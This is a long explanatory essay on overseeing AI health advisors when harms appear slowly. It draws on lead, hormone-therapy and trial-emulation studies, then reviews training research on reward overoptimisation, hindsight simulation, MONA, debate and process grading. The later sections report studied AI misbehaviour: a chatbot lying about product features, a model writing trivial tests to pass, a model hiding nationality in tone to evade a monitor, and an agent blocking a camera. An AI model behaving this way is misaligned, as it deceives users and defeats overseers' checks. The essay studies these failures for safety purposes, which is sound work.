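Lead harms children without causing obvious symptoms. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured it in the dentine of children's teeth, which stores lead and so records past exposure. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compares 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low. The high-lead group scored significantly lower on an IQ test, and none of 39 other variables explained the difference. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children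 whose teeth the team had analysed. The higher the lead level, the more problems teachers reported. Ten years later, according to a review by Lanphear (2024), the high-lead children were 7.4 times as likely to have dropped out of school.

A study of 158 children is small. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so Needleman's team had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about seven points or more. Smaller effects needed more children. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pools 1,333 children from seven cohorts, which are groups that researchers follow over time, in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. The researchers adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for how stimulating the home was. They then estimated how much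 IQ fell as lead in the blood rose:

| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Estimated loss of IQ points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

The total is 6.9 points. A 2019 *Erratum* by Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues corrected mistakes in the Boston data without changing the conclusions. *Pediatric Exposures to Neurotoxicants* puts the total at 6.7.

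The first few micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood do the most harm, and official limits allowed them for decades. The US threshold for undue exposure was 40 micrograms from 1971 and 30 from 1978. A doctor who told a mother in 1975 that her son's level of 35 was acceptable was following the official standard, and an AI advisor trained and graded on that standard would have said the same.

No parent could have noticed the loss, but if a population's average IQ falls from 100 to 96.1, the share of children below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 4.1%.

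Lead is much easier to study than the preservative because researchers can measure IQ in every child, whereas only about one adult in 25 gets the cancer. Detecting a 3.9-point difference in IQ takes about 230 children per group. An overseer looking for slow harm should therefore prefer outcomes that can be measured in everyone, such as test scores, lung capacity or kidney function, if they matter in themselves.

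Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the pooled analysis had not fully controlled for family circumstances. Of several blood measurements, the researchers had relied on the one taken closest to the IQ test because it had the strongest link with IQ. Ernhart thought this link might partly reflect the child's surroundings. Such confounding could well affect the size of the estimate, but it is less likely to explain the whole effect. Leaving out any one of the seven cohorts changed the estimate by at most about 13%, and the same confounding would have to occur in places as different as Boston and Mexico City.

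### Why hormone therapy seemed to protect the heart

In the 1980s and 1990s many doctors believed that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women from heart disease. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 analysis that combined the observational studies. In that analysis, the relative risk of coronary heart disease was 0.70 for women taking oestrogen alone and 0.66 for those taking oestrogen with progestin, and both confidence intervals were well below 1.

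The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. In 2002, after five years, the women on hormones had 29% more coronary heart disease (95% confidence interval 2% to 63%) and 41% more strokes. A companion trial of oestrogen alone found neither benefit nor harm to the heart.

Confounding can produce a gap like this. In an invented example, 2% of women with healthy habits and 4% of other women get heart disease, and hormones don't affect the risk. If 80% of hormone users have healthy habits but only 20% of non-users do, the users' risk is 2.4% and the non-users' is 3.6%. The relative risk is 0.67, almost the same as in the real cohorts.

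Researchers adjust for this by comparing users and non-users who have the same habits. With perfect records, the false benefit disappears. But if the questionnaire misclassifies one woman in five, the relative risk is 0.71 among women recorded as healthy and 0.77 among the rest, so the adjustment has removed less than a third of the false benefit. Ernhart made the same kind of complaint about lead. An AI advisor should not take the phrase "adjusted for lifestyle" in a paper to mean that lifestyle no longer matters.

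Habits were probably only part of the problem with the hormone studies. Many of them counted women who had been taking hormones for years, so they could have missed women who had heart attacks soon after starting. In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the main cohorts, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The starters' risk of heart disease was 1.42 times as high in the first two years, though with a wide confidence interval (0.92 to 2.20), and 0.96 times as high over the whole follow-up. Most of the apparent protection disappeared when the same women's records were analyzed this way.

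The observational studies and the trials still partly disagree. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers research published between 2000 and 2019, and its observational studies still show 21% fewer heart attacks among users. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, and the effect seems to depend on how soon after menopause a woman starts. Both kinds of study show that hormones raise the risk of blood clots in the veins. An overseer who grades advice on hormone therapy should check that the advisor asks about age and medical history before it says anything about heart risk.

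### Imitating a trial, and checking the imitation

Hernán's approach is now called target trial emulation. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, recommend treating an observational study as an attempt to copy a randomised trial that nobody can run. *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* describes three steps. Researchers define a causal question, write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, and explain how they will copy each part of it with existing data. The protocol specifies who is eligible, what the groups do, when follow-up starts and what outcome counts.

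The choice of start date can bias a comparison. Suppose an overseer compares people who ate the preservative for ten years with people who never ate it. Everyone in the first group must have survived those ten years, so the group looks healthy whatever the preservative does. Researchers call this immortal time bias. An emulation avoids it by putting people into groups on their start date and counting everything that happens afterwards.

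Researchers can also use emulation to study long exposures. *Physical activity across mid-life and mortality outcomes in Australian women* emulates a trial in which women aged about 50 would either meet exercise recommendations for 15 years or not meet them. A real trial could not easily keep participants on either plan for that long.

Researchers can test the method where real trials exist. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* explains that the team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry rules it could find in such data. The correlation between the emulated and real results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect.

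A broader but less encouraging review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results. The correlation was 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely copied the trial's design. In 79% of all pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance would explain.

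We can learn little from these figures about everyday advice on long-term exposures. Of the 106 pairs, 99 concerned drugs, and Wang and colleagues left out lifestyle and behavioural interventions. Only eight pairs involved a treatment with a delayed effect, and delayed effects were associated with worse agreement.

The errors are also large relative to the harms at issue here. The emulations' risk ratios averaged 9% below the trials' for major cardiovascular events and 20% above them for respiratory outcomes. A 9% underestimate would turn the preservative's relative risk of 1.05 into 0.96, making it appear to prevent cancer. Emulation would easily have detected the harm from smoking, and might well detect a preservative that doubled the risk, but it cannot reliably detect a 5% increase. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects even to the word "emulation",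 because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

A negative control is an outcome that the exposure should not affect, and it helps to detect confounding. If exposed people have more of it, the groups differ in some other way. For Doll and colleagues, a set of 13 cancers that nobody had firmly tied to smoking served as a negative control. Each year these cancers killed 63 in every 100,000 current smokers and 66 in every 100,000 men who had never smoked. If smokers had simply been less healthy people, or if doctors had been quicker to record cancer in them, these deaths should probably have been more common among smokers too.

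The same study did find that smokers died more often from accidents, injuries and poisoning, which the researchers put down mainly to drinking and a willingness to take risks. These deaths made up less than 3% of smokers' excess mortality, so they hardly affect the conclusion about smoking.

An overseer studying the preservative could check whether people who eat it also break more bones, but the check has to be as precise as the finding it tests. The 13 cancers caused 638 deaths, and even if those had been split evenly between two groups, chance could have moved the ratio by about 15% either way. That is precise enough to check a relative risk of 15 but not one of 1.05.

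### Testing an advisor on questions settled since

All these studies assess an exposure. An overseer can use their results to assess an AI advisor by running a backtest. The overseer asks the advisor questions from the past, limits it to the knowledge of the time, and compares its answers with what researchers later learned. For example, the overseer might pose as a healthy woman in 1997 who asks whether hormones will protect her heart. A good answer would say that hormone users have about a third less heart disease but also tend to be healthier to begin with, and that no large trial has yet counted heart attacks in women like her.

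However, every current model has read about the Women's Health Initiative. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the resulting error as the average amount by which a backtest understates how wrong the model would be without knowing the outcome. Suppose the overseer asks for the probability that the trial will find more heart disease among women on hormones. The score is the squared gap between that probability and 1, because the trial did find more, and lower is better. A forecaster in 1997 might say 20% and score 0.64. A model that remembers the result might say 95% and score 0.0025, but nearly all of that improvement would come from memory.

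Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) finds that a model may avoid mentioning later events while its forecasts still benefit from them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes software that checks the date of each claim and lets only verified claims into the final answer. This is an improvement, but a model trained on the trial's outcome could still select the true facts from 1997 that point towards harm.

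Letting the model search old documents can also leak information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. The article was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, so its presence in the results was a clue to that event.

A cleaner solution is to leave the later text out of training. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces a series of small models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before its cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers chat models built on the same principle. Other families have cutoffs going back to 2000, so researchers could test the hormone question on a model whose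 training data stops at 2001 and doesn't include the answer.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes back much further. A model with that cutoff could answer questions about tobacco, asbestos and lead paint, and we now have a century of later evidence on all three. The test would also be fair. Lanphear's review notes that in 1912 the physician William Osler named lead as a cause of hardened arteries, so a careful reader of the medicine of the day had grounds for a warning.

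Even here, later knowledge gets in. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on nineteenth-century London texts that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Fine-tuning can add more if today's doctors write the example answers or the rubric for a model with a 2001 cutoff, because they will draw on 2026 medicine. DatedGPT therefore uses a separate set of instructions for each cutoff year.

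The choice of questions can also spoil a backtest. An overseer looking for exposures whose effects are now settled will think first of famous reversals such as hormones and beta-carotene. An advisor that always distrusted the consensus would score well on those but give poor advice on other exposures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends choosing questions that someone could plausibly have asked at the time. Here, that means listing every exposure in dispute in, say, 1997, including the many that turned out to be harmless. The list might still be short. If it had 30 questions and the advisor got 21 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from just over 50% to about 85%.

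The overseer should also separate bad reasoning from bad luck. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) splits a standard set of fact-checking questions into what people could have known when someone made each claim and what they could only have learned later. An overseer who applied the same split to health advice would give full marks to an advisor that correctly described the evidence available in 1997, and would record separately whether the advice turned out to be right.

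Backtests of dated models already exist, but mostly in finance, where DatedGPT found that knowledge of the future significantly improved apparent forecasts. Applying them to chronic exposures is a short step that an overseer could take now. The main drawback is that the dated models are much smaller and weaker than the advisors people use. A backtest would therefore show whether a training method works, for example whether rubrics make a model more honest about weak evidence, but it would not certify the advisors themselves.

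### Linking advice to health records

An overseer could instead follow the people who received the advice. With users' permission, the company would record the date, topic, model version and verdict, and a health registry would match those users to later diagnoses. The British doctors study did much the same with questionnaires and death certificates, and traced more than 99% of the men it tried to follow to the end.

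Reverse causality would be a serious problem. A man whose hands have started to shake may well ask a chatbot whether his solvent is safe. If he is diagnosed with Parkinson's disease two years later, he will count as someone who fell ill after receiving advice, although the disease came first. The overseer could ignore diagnoses made in the first several years after the advice, but early signs of Parkinson's can appear long before diagnosis.

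Comparing people who asked before and after a change of model is fairer. Suppose the version in use in April reassures people about the solvent, and a version released in May warns them. People who asked in April probably resemble people who asked in June, and neither group chose which answer it got. An overseer could treat this as an emulated trial that each person enters on the day they asked. The comparison would weaken over time, because some of the April users would ask again and get the warning.

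Privacy is the strongest argument against linking records. Conversations about health can reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or an illness that the user has told nobody about. The study needs little of this information, so the company could send the registry only a coded identifier and the few fields listed above, and the registry could return only counts for each group. Somebody would still have to keep, for 30 years, the key that connects codes to people. The company might not last that long, so a public body would be a better keeper.

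Consent should be a separate choice that users can reverse. No relevant ethics committee existed to review the doctors study in 1951, though 467 of the men later asked for no more questionnaires. People who agree to take part will differ from those who refuse. This is tolerable if the overseer compares consenting April users with consenting June users and the two versions attract similar volunteers.

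Long-term linkage of this kind has worked for smoking. With chatbots, it is still only a possibility for slow diseases. The public has used chatbots widely only since late 2022, which is too recent for anyone to have counted any cancers their advice might cause.

### Giving different users different answers

The overseer could remove the confounding by randomly giving consenting users either a reassuring or a cautious answer about the preservative. The overseer would then have to compare everyone who got one answer with everyone who got the other, whether or not they followed the advice. Comparing only those who followed it would bring confounding back, because people who follow health advice tend to be healthier in other ways.

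Including every user, whether or not the advice changed what they ate, dilutes the effect. Suppose 60% of users who read the reassuring answer go on to eat the preservative daily, and 40% of those who read the cautious one do. The advice has then changed what one person in five does. Cancer risk is 4.0% without the preservative and 4.2% with it, so the two groups' risks are 4.12% and 4.08%. The difference falls to a fifth of its size, from 0.2 percentage points to 0.04. The required sample varies with the inverse square of the difference, so it grows 25-fold, from 154,000 per group to about 3.9 million.

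An effect is hard to detect in a randomized trial when the two groups end up behaving similarly. In the late 1960s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose randomly assigned 1,445 male smokers in London to receive personal advice to stop or to carry on as usual. After 20 years the advised men had 7% fewer deaths and 11% less lung cancer, but chance could explain both differences. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about 15-fold, yet the trial could not prove that advice against it saved lives, because many advised men kept smoking and some of the others quit. The Women's Health Initiative tested calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women but let them take their own supplements. Bolland, Grey and colleagues (2015) report in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* that 44% of the placebo group were doing so.

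When researchers can measure an outcome in everyone, a trial of feasible size can detect the effect of advice that only some people follow. If one family in five acted on advice about lead, and acting on it saved a child 3.9 IQ points, a trial would need about 5,800 children per group. Nobody should withhold a warning about lead to run such a trial, but a company could randomly give some parents the standard warning and others the same warning with a reminder a month later.

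The ethics of the trial depend on what would happen without it. With 3.9 million people per group, the reassuring answer would lead to about 1,500 more cancers than the cautious one. The trial causes those cancers compared with warning everybody, but prevents about as many compared with reassuring everybody, as the company might otherwise have done. Before the trial, nobody knows which comparison is right, and a needless warning also does harm if people give up a cheap food that keeps well.

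Uncertainty about which treatment is better is the usual justification for randomising patients, and a company should randomise advice only when there is similar uncertainty about which answer is better. An independent panel should agree that both answers are defensible, and a separate group should watch the results and be able to stop the trial. Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is not adequate consent. Users would need to know that the answer they see is one of two, which might make them trust it less and dilute the effect further. The company would also owe them a correction if the evidence changed, so it would need a way to reach them decades later.

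For slow diseases, a randomised trial of chatbot advice is, like record linkage, still only a possibility. A smaller trial that measures only what people eat is practical today. It would need only about 94 people per group to detect a difference between 60% and 40% eating the preservative, and could give an answer within weeks. Multiplying that 20-percentage-point change in behaviour by the excess risk from a population study, 0.2 percentage points, gives the same 0.04-percentage-point difference that the giant trial would have been designed to detect. The estimate of behaviour would be reliable, at least for the weeks the trial covered, but the estimate of risk would have all the weaknesses of the hormone studies. If confounding had hidden the preservative's harm, the calculation would show no harm from the advice either.

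## Experiments on training AI advisors without real outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer almost as soon as the model writes it, so developers cannot wait for population studies and have to reward something other than health. Researchers have tried several substitutes, mostly in shopping, programming and games, where they could look up the right answer afterwards and see what the model had learned from the substitute.

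### Training too hard on an imperfect score

Suppose raters prefer answers about solvents to be clear and reassuring. Early in training, the model raises its score mainly by writing more clearly, so its advice gets better. Once the answers are as clear as they can be, the model can raise its score only by reassuring people more, and its advice gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this later stage, in which a higher score on the proxy goes with a lower true reward.

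In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because asking people for every judgment would have cost too much. They trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell.

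The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The coefficient α describes how quickly answers improve at first, and β how quickly the proxy's faults catch up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the proxy picks from about 150 answers. If it picks from 22,000, the gold score is only 0.75, although the proxy rates the winning answer more highly than before. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get before it fell.

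Training without a reward model does not avoid the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites later work that found the same rise and fall when developers trained a model directly on raters' preferences. The weak verifier that Mahmoud and colleagues used for medical rubrics produced a similar failure.

A developer who has a gold score can stop training when it peaks. In practice, they might pay for a few very careful human ratings every week and stop when the ratings start to fall. This works for faults that careful raters can see. But the gold model in the experiment represented raters' judgments rather than health outcomes. If careful raters cannot tell false reassurance about a solvent from true reassurance, their ratings will keep rising after the advice has started to get worse.

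### Showing the rater what happens next

One remedy is to let raters see the consequences of advice before they grade it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated consequences, a method they call hindsight simulation.

The main setting is an online shop. A customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three models or buy nothing. The chatbot can see a table listing each television's price and eight features, with some features left unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them. The researchers score the result by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a television without the required feature scores −1. Buying one with the feature scores the lowest price among the models that have it, divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

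Language models played every role in training. A small model gave the advice, and a simulated customer decided what to buy. A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then simulated the outcome, such as the customer finding out at home that the television is not 8K. After the outcomes were simulated, a simulated rater compared two such episodes and marked the better one. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and trained the adviser to produce episodes like the preferred ones. As a baseline, they trained another copy in the standard way, with the rater judging before the outcome was known.

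Under standard training, one small model's ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The model had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Under hindsight training, its ratings reached only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. The result under standard training is overoptimisation again, this time measured against what customers got instead of against a second reward model.

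Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and divided them among ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the chatbot with standard training and ten used the one with hindsight training. Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed. They then bought something or left without buying, and rated the chatbot. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

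| | Standard RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned products | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. A person's first rating correlated significantly with how well the purchase turned out under hindsight training but not under standard training, so honest advice also made that rating more informative. The study is small and the advice was about televisions, but the differences in the lower three rows are far too large to be due to chance.

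### Why a poor simulator works for televisions but not for chemicals

Simulated outcomes helped even though the simulator makes mistakes, because lying can still score worse than honesty on average. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, none of the three televisions is 8K, and the simulator gets this wrong one time in five. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and the score is 0. If it says that the cheapest television is 8K, the customer buys it. The simulator then shows a disappointed customer (−1) four times in five and a satisfied one (+1) one time in five. The lie scores −0.6 on average, so training discourages it. Lying would score better than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

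A rater who judges at the end of the conversation has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot's claims influence that guess. Liang and colleagues avoid this by withholding the conversation from the simulator. The chatbot can then affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer does, so a false claim no longer improves the grade by raising hopes. They also tested a weaker simulator, the same small model that gave the advice. True utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the large simulator but far above −0.71.

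Suppose a user asks whether the preservative from the earlier example is safe to eat every day, and the published literature wrongly treats it as harmless. In the simulation, a user who is told it is safe eats it for 40 years and stays as healthy as anyone else, while a user who is warned gives up cheap sausages and is no healthier for it. The rater sees these outcomes and prefers the reassuring answer, so training strengthens the mistake. The simulator's errors do not depend on what the advisor says in the conversation, which is enough to remove the advisor's incentive to mislead. But the simulator and the advisor learned from the same literature, so they make the same error about the preservative. Similarly, a simulator built in 1985 would probably have shown beta-carotene reducing smokers' risk of lung cancer, although trials later found that it raised the risk.

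Even if a simulator uses the right figures, a rater who sees one simulated life per answer will hardly ever see the harm, because the preservative adds a cancer to only about one life in 500. The developer should instead show the rater the cancer rates with and without the preservative, 4.2% and 4.0%, or average over a very large number of simulated lives. Simulating that many lives takes little compute, which solves the sample-size problem, but the result is only a precise statement of the assumptions built into the simulator.

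The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on what a short one can miss. Let each year count γ times as much as the year before, and let R be the difference between the best and worst that one year can bring. Ignoring everything after year N can then shift a comparison between two advisors by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.97, a five-year simulation may leave out up to 83% of the largest possible difference, and a 40-year simulation up to 29%. The shopping outcomes arrived in a single step, and the researchers warn that one simple query to a simulator may not capture causes that work through many stages over a long period.

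### Approving each step and ignoring the result

An AI advisor working for a regulator might search for studies, summarise them and then recommend a limit. If the developer rewards it when reviewers accept the limit, it may learn to search and summarise in ways that make acceptance more likely, for instance by leaving out a study that counts against the limit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the reward for that step plus all later rewards, usually with a discount γ for delay:

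r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises only

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's approval of the first step, a judgment of how useful that step will be later on. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the step led to. The advisor can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The researchers at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that it had never seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

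In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as sound, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same finances needed "careful consideration". The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the label did not change its decisions.

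The third experiment was a simple grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward, but MONA did not. Somewhat inaccurate approval still trained useful behaviour, although the less accurate the approval was, the further ahead the agent had to optimise to do well.

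The loan experiment should worry anyone who plans to use AI to summarise toxicology. An advisor rewarded for recommendations that reviewers accept could learn to describe unwelcome studies in slightly more doubtful language, and a reviewer who read the summary might not object to any of it. An overseer could adapt the researchers' check by swapping the name of the chemical or its manufacturer and seeing whether the advisor describes the same data differently.

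MONA can keep an AI from learning good actions that its overseer would not approve. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would probably not have taught it. The researchers do not recommend the method for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and patch most bad behaviour.

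MONA gives up what a system could learn from real outcomes. This matters little for an advisor on chronic exposures, which has almost no outcomes to learn from anyway, but the advisor also loses the chance to be right when its overseer is wrong. For example, an advisor that correctly suspected in 1985 that beta-carotene was harmful would have earned little approval for saying so.

MONA also does not help with a bad answer given in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot fix sycophancy, so it would not have stopped the chatbot from reassuring the man in the garage. They also criticise hindsight simulation. In another version of the loan experiment, they based approval of the summary on what a frozen copy of the model then decided. Because approval now depended on the result, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone. They conclude that foresight is the safer basis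 for training very capable systems.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Hindsight clearly helped in the shop, which involves one short conversation and a fact that somebody can look up. A chemical assessment involves many steps, and rewarding the result gives the advisor a reason to use the early ones to prepare a misleading case. A developer could reasonably use hindsight for short chats about checkable facts and MONA for longer assessments.

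### Grading the reasoning, or making two models argue

MONA depends on an overseer who can judge individual steps. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from mathematics. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school arithmetic problems, grading either each step or only the final answer. Both methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but models graded only on answers more often reached the right one by faulty reasoning. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems and had graders each choose the best of 1,860 attempts at each problem. A grader trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

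The finding about faulty reasoning is encouraging for an overseer who cannot check the final answer, because grading the steps is meant to catch lucky guesses. But anyone competent can verify a step in arithmetic, and only some steps in a chemical assessment are as easy to check, such as whether a study had a control group. On harder questions, such as whether a kidney tumour in male rats matters for people, the grader may share the advisor's error.

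The written steps may also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer who rewards good-looking steps might therefore be rewarding an explanation the model wrote to support a conclusion it had already reached. Lindsey's team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until those are reliable, an overseer can at least check the cited studies, which doesn't require knowing how the model reasoned.

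Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, reduces the overseer's work. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. In a chemical assessment with 50 studies, the judge doesn't have to check them all, because each debater has an incentive to point out the worst flaw in the other's case.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models with questions about short stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judge could see which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Judges that were also language models improved from 48% to 76%. In this experiment, judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, contrary to the worry that the better arguer would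 win regardless of the truth.

In that experiment, however, the story always contained the answer. The garage question is similar because the Camp Lejeune study exists. If one debater argued that the solvent does no lasting harm, the other could quote the study, and a judge who had never heard of it could check the quotation. But in 1985, a debater arguing that beta-carotene capsules cause lung cancer would have had no trial to quote, and would have deserved to lose on the evidence available at the time. It could have shown at most that nobody had tested the capsules.

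When the evidence exists, process-based oversight and debate fail in different ways. A lone grader may overlook a study that an opponent in a debate would probably bring up. But an opponent may also win with a clever point about a minor flaw, which a grader with a fixed checklist would give less weight. Using both seems sensible for an agency, though probably too slow for every question someone asks on a phone.

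### A game in which the future can be replayed

A judge can be trained on the actual outcomes of advice instead of assessing how good the advice looks. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) could do this in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* because they worked with a computer game.

In Freeciv, players build cities, research technologies and fight one another over many turns. A scoreboard shows who is ahead, but a player who invests in the future may trail for a long time and finish with more points. The researchers call a pair of positions a scoreboard trap when the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. About 26% of pairs in Freeciv are traps: 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. Across eight strategy games, the share ranged from 8% to 68%. The scoreboard is a surrogate endpoint and, like medical ones, is most reliable when the true endpoint is close.

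The team built software that saves a game, runs it forward to the end several times and averages the final scores. They then trained a small language model on 10,800 pairs of positions to predict which would end better. On traps from games it had not seen, the model was right 77.5% of the time. Five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, were right 26% to 34% of the time, well below chance. Their answers mostly followed the scoreboard, and a warning in the prompt that scores can mislead barely helped.

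Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the judge on the same pairs of positions and changed only the source of the labels. The copy trained on the results of replayed games was right on 61.0% of traps, while the copy trained on a leading model's opinions was right on 39.1%, hardly better than the leading model's own 33.0%. Training on thousands of the model's opinions thus mostly reproduced its mistakes. An AI advisor trained on the opinions of a model that wrongly rates a preservative as harmless should mostly repeat that mistake too.

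The replay judge was a useful but incomplete reward for training players. With 80 turns left, when traps are common, players trained on it gained 8.94 points, against 5.04 for players rewarded only at the end of the game and 0.83 for players rewarded by the scoreboard. At the start of the game, the judge's scores barely distinguished good positions from bad. For the full 120 turns, the best method used a simpler reward early and the judge later, but the resulting player scored 23.35 points, barely more than the 23.29 scored by a player trained on the scoreboard throughout.

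Nobody can run the same population forward twice, once with the preservative and once without. The closest equivalent to a replayed game is a settled question, such as the effect of beta-carotene on smokers, and each of these took thousands of people and many years to settle. There are probably hundreds of such questions, not 10,800. A judge trained on them would also face chemicals unlike any in its training. Even switching to a different set of rules for the same game lowered the replay judge's accuracy on traps from 77.5% to 59.2%.

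A developer might still train a small judge on settled exposures, or use them to choose between judges trained in other ways. Because there are so few settled exposures, the developer would be wise to reserve at least half for testing.

### Asking users how things turned out

For some kinds of advice, the developer can wait a while and then ask users about it. Anderson and colleagues object to judging advice by what users endorse at the end of a turn. They want every large provider to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

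Researchers have suggested three training signals. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering sympathy without endorsing a doubtful belief. A more expensive option is to use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The most expensive is to follow up with people and prefer conversations that left them with less regret.

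The last signal suits their subject, which is relationships, habits and hard decisions, but not the garage case, because the man will never learn that the conversation mattered. A predictive model would need examples of advice linked to disease decades later, and none exist. Only the signal that is easiest to collect would work here. A developer could reward an advisor for stating, in an answer about a solvent, how large a harm the studies could have missed. Anderson and colleagues rightly say that researchers must validate such features against outcomes that matter. For chronic exposures, researchers would have to do this with settled cases.

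The paper answers four objections. One is that ordinary preference training is the right default because most people like the result. The paper replies that it can remain the default, since the new mode is optional. Another is that changes to the product, such as a menu of roles, would be enough. The paper replies that a model trained for approval will keep undermining those changes. This fits the shopping experiment, where the training itself taught the chatbot to lie.

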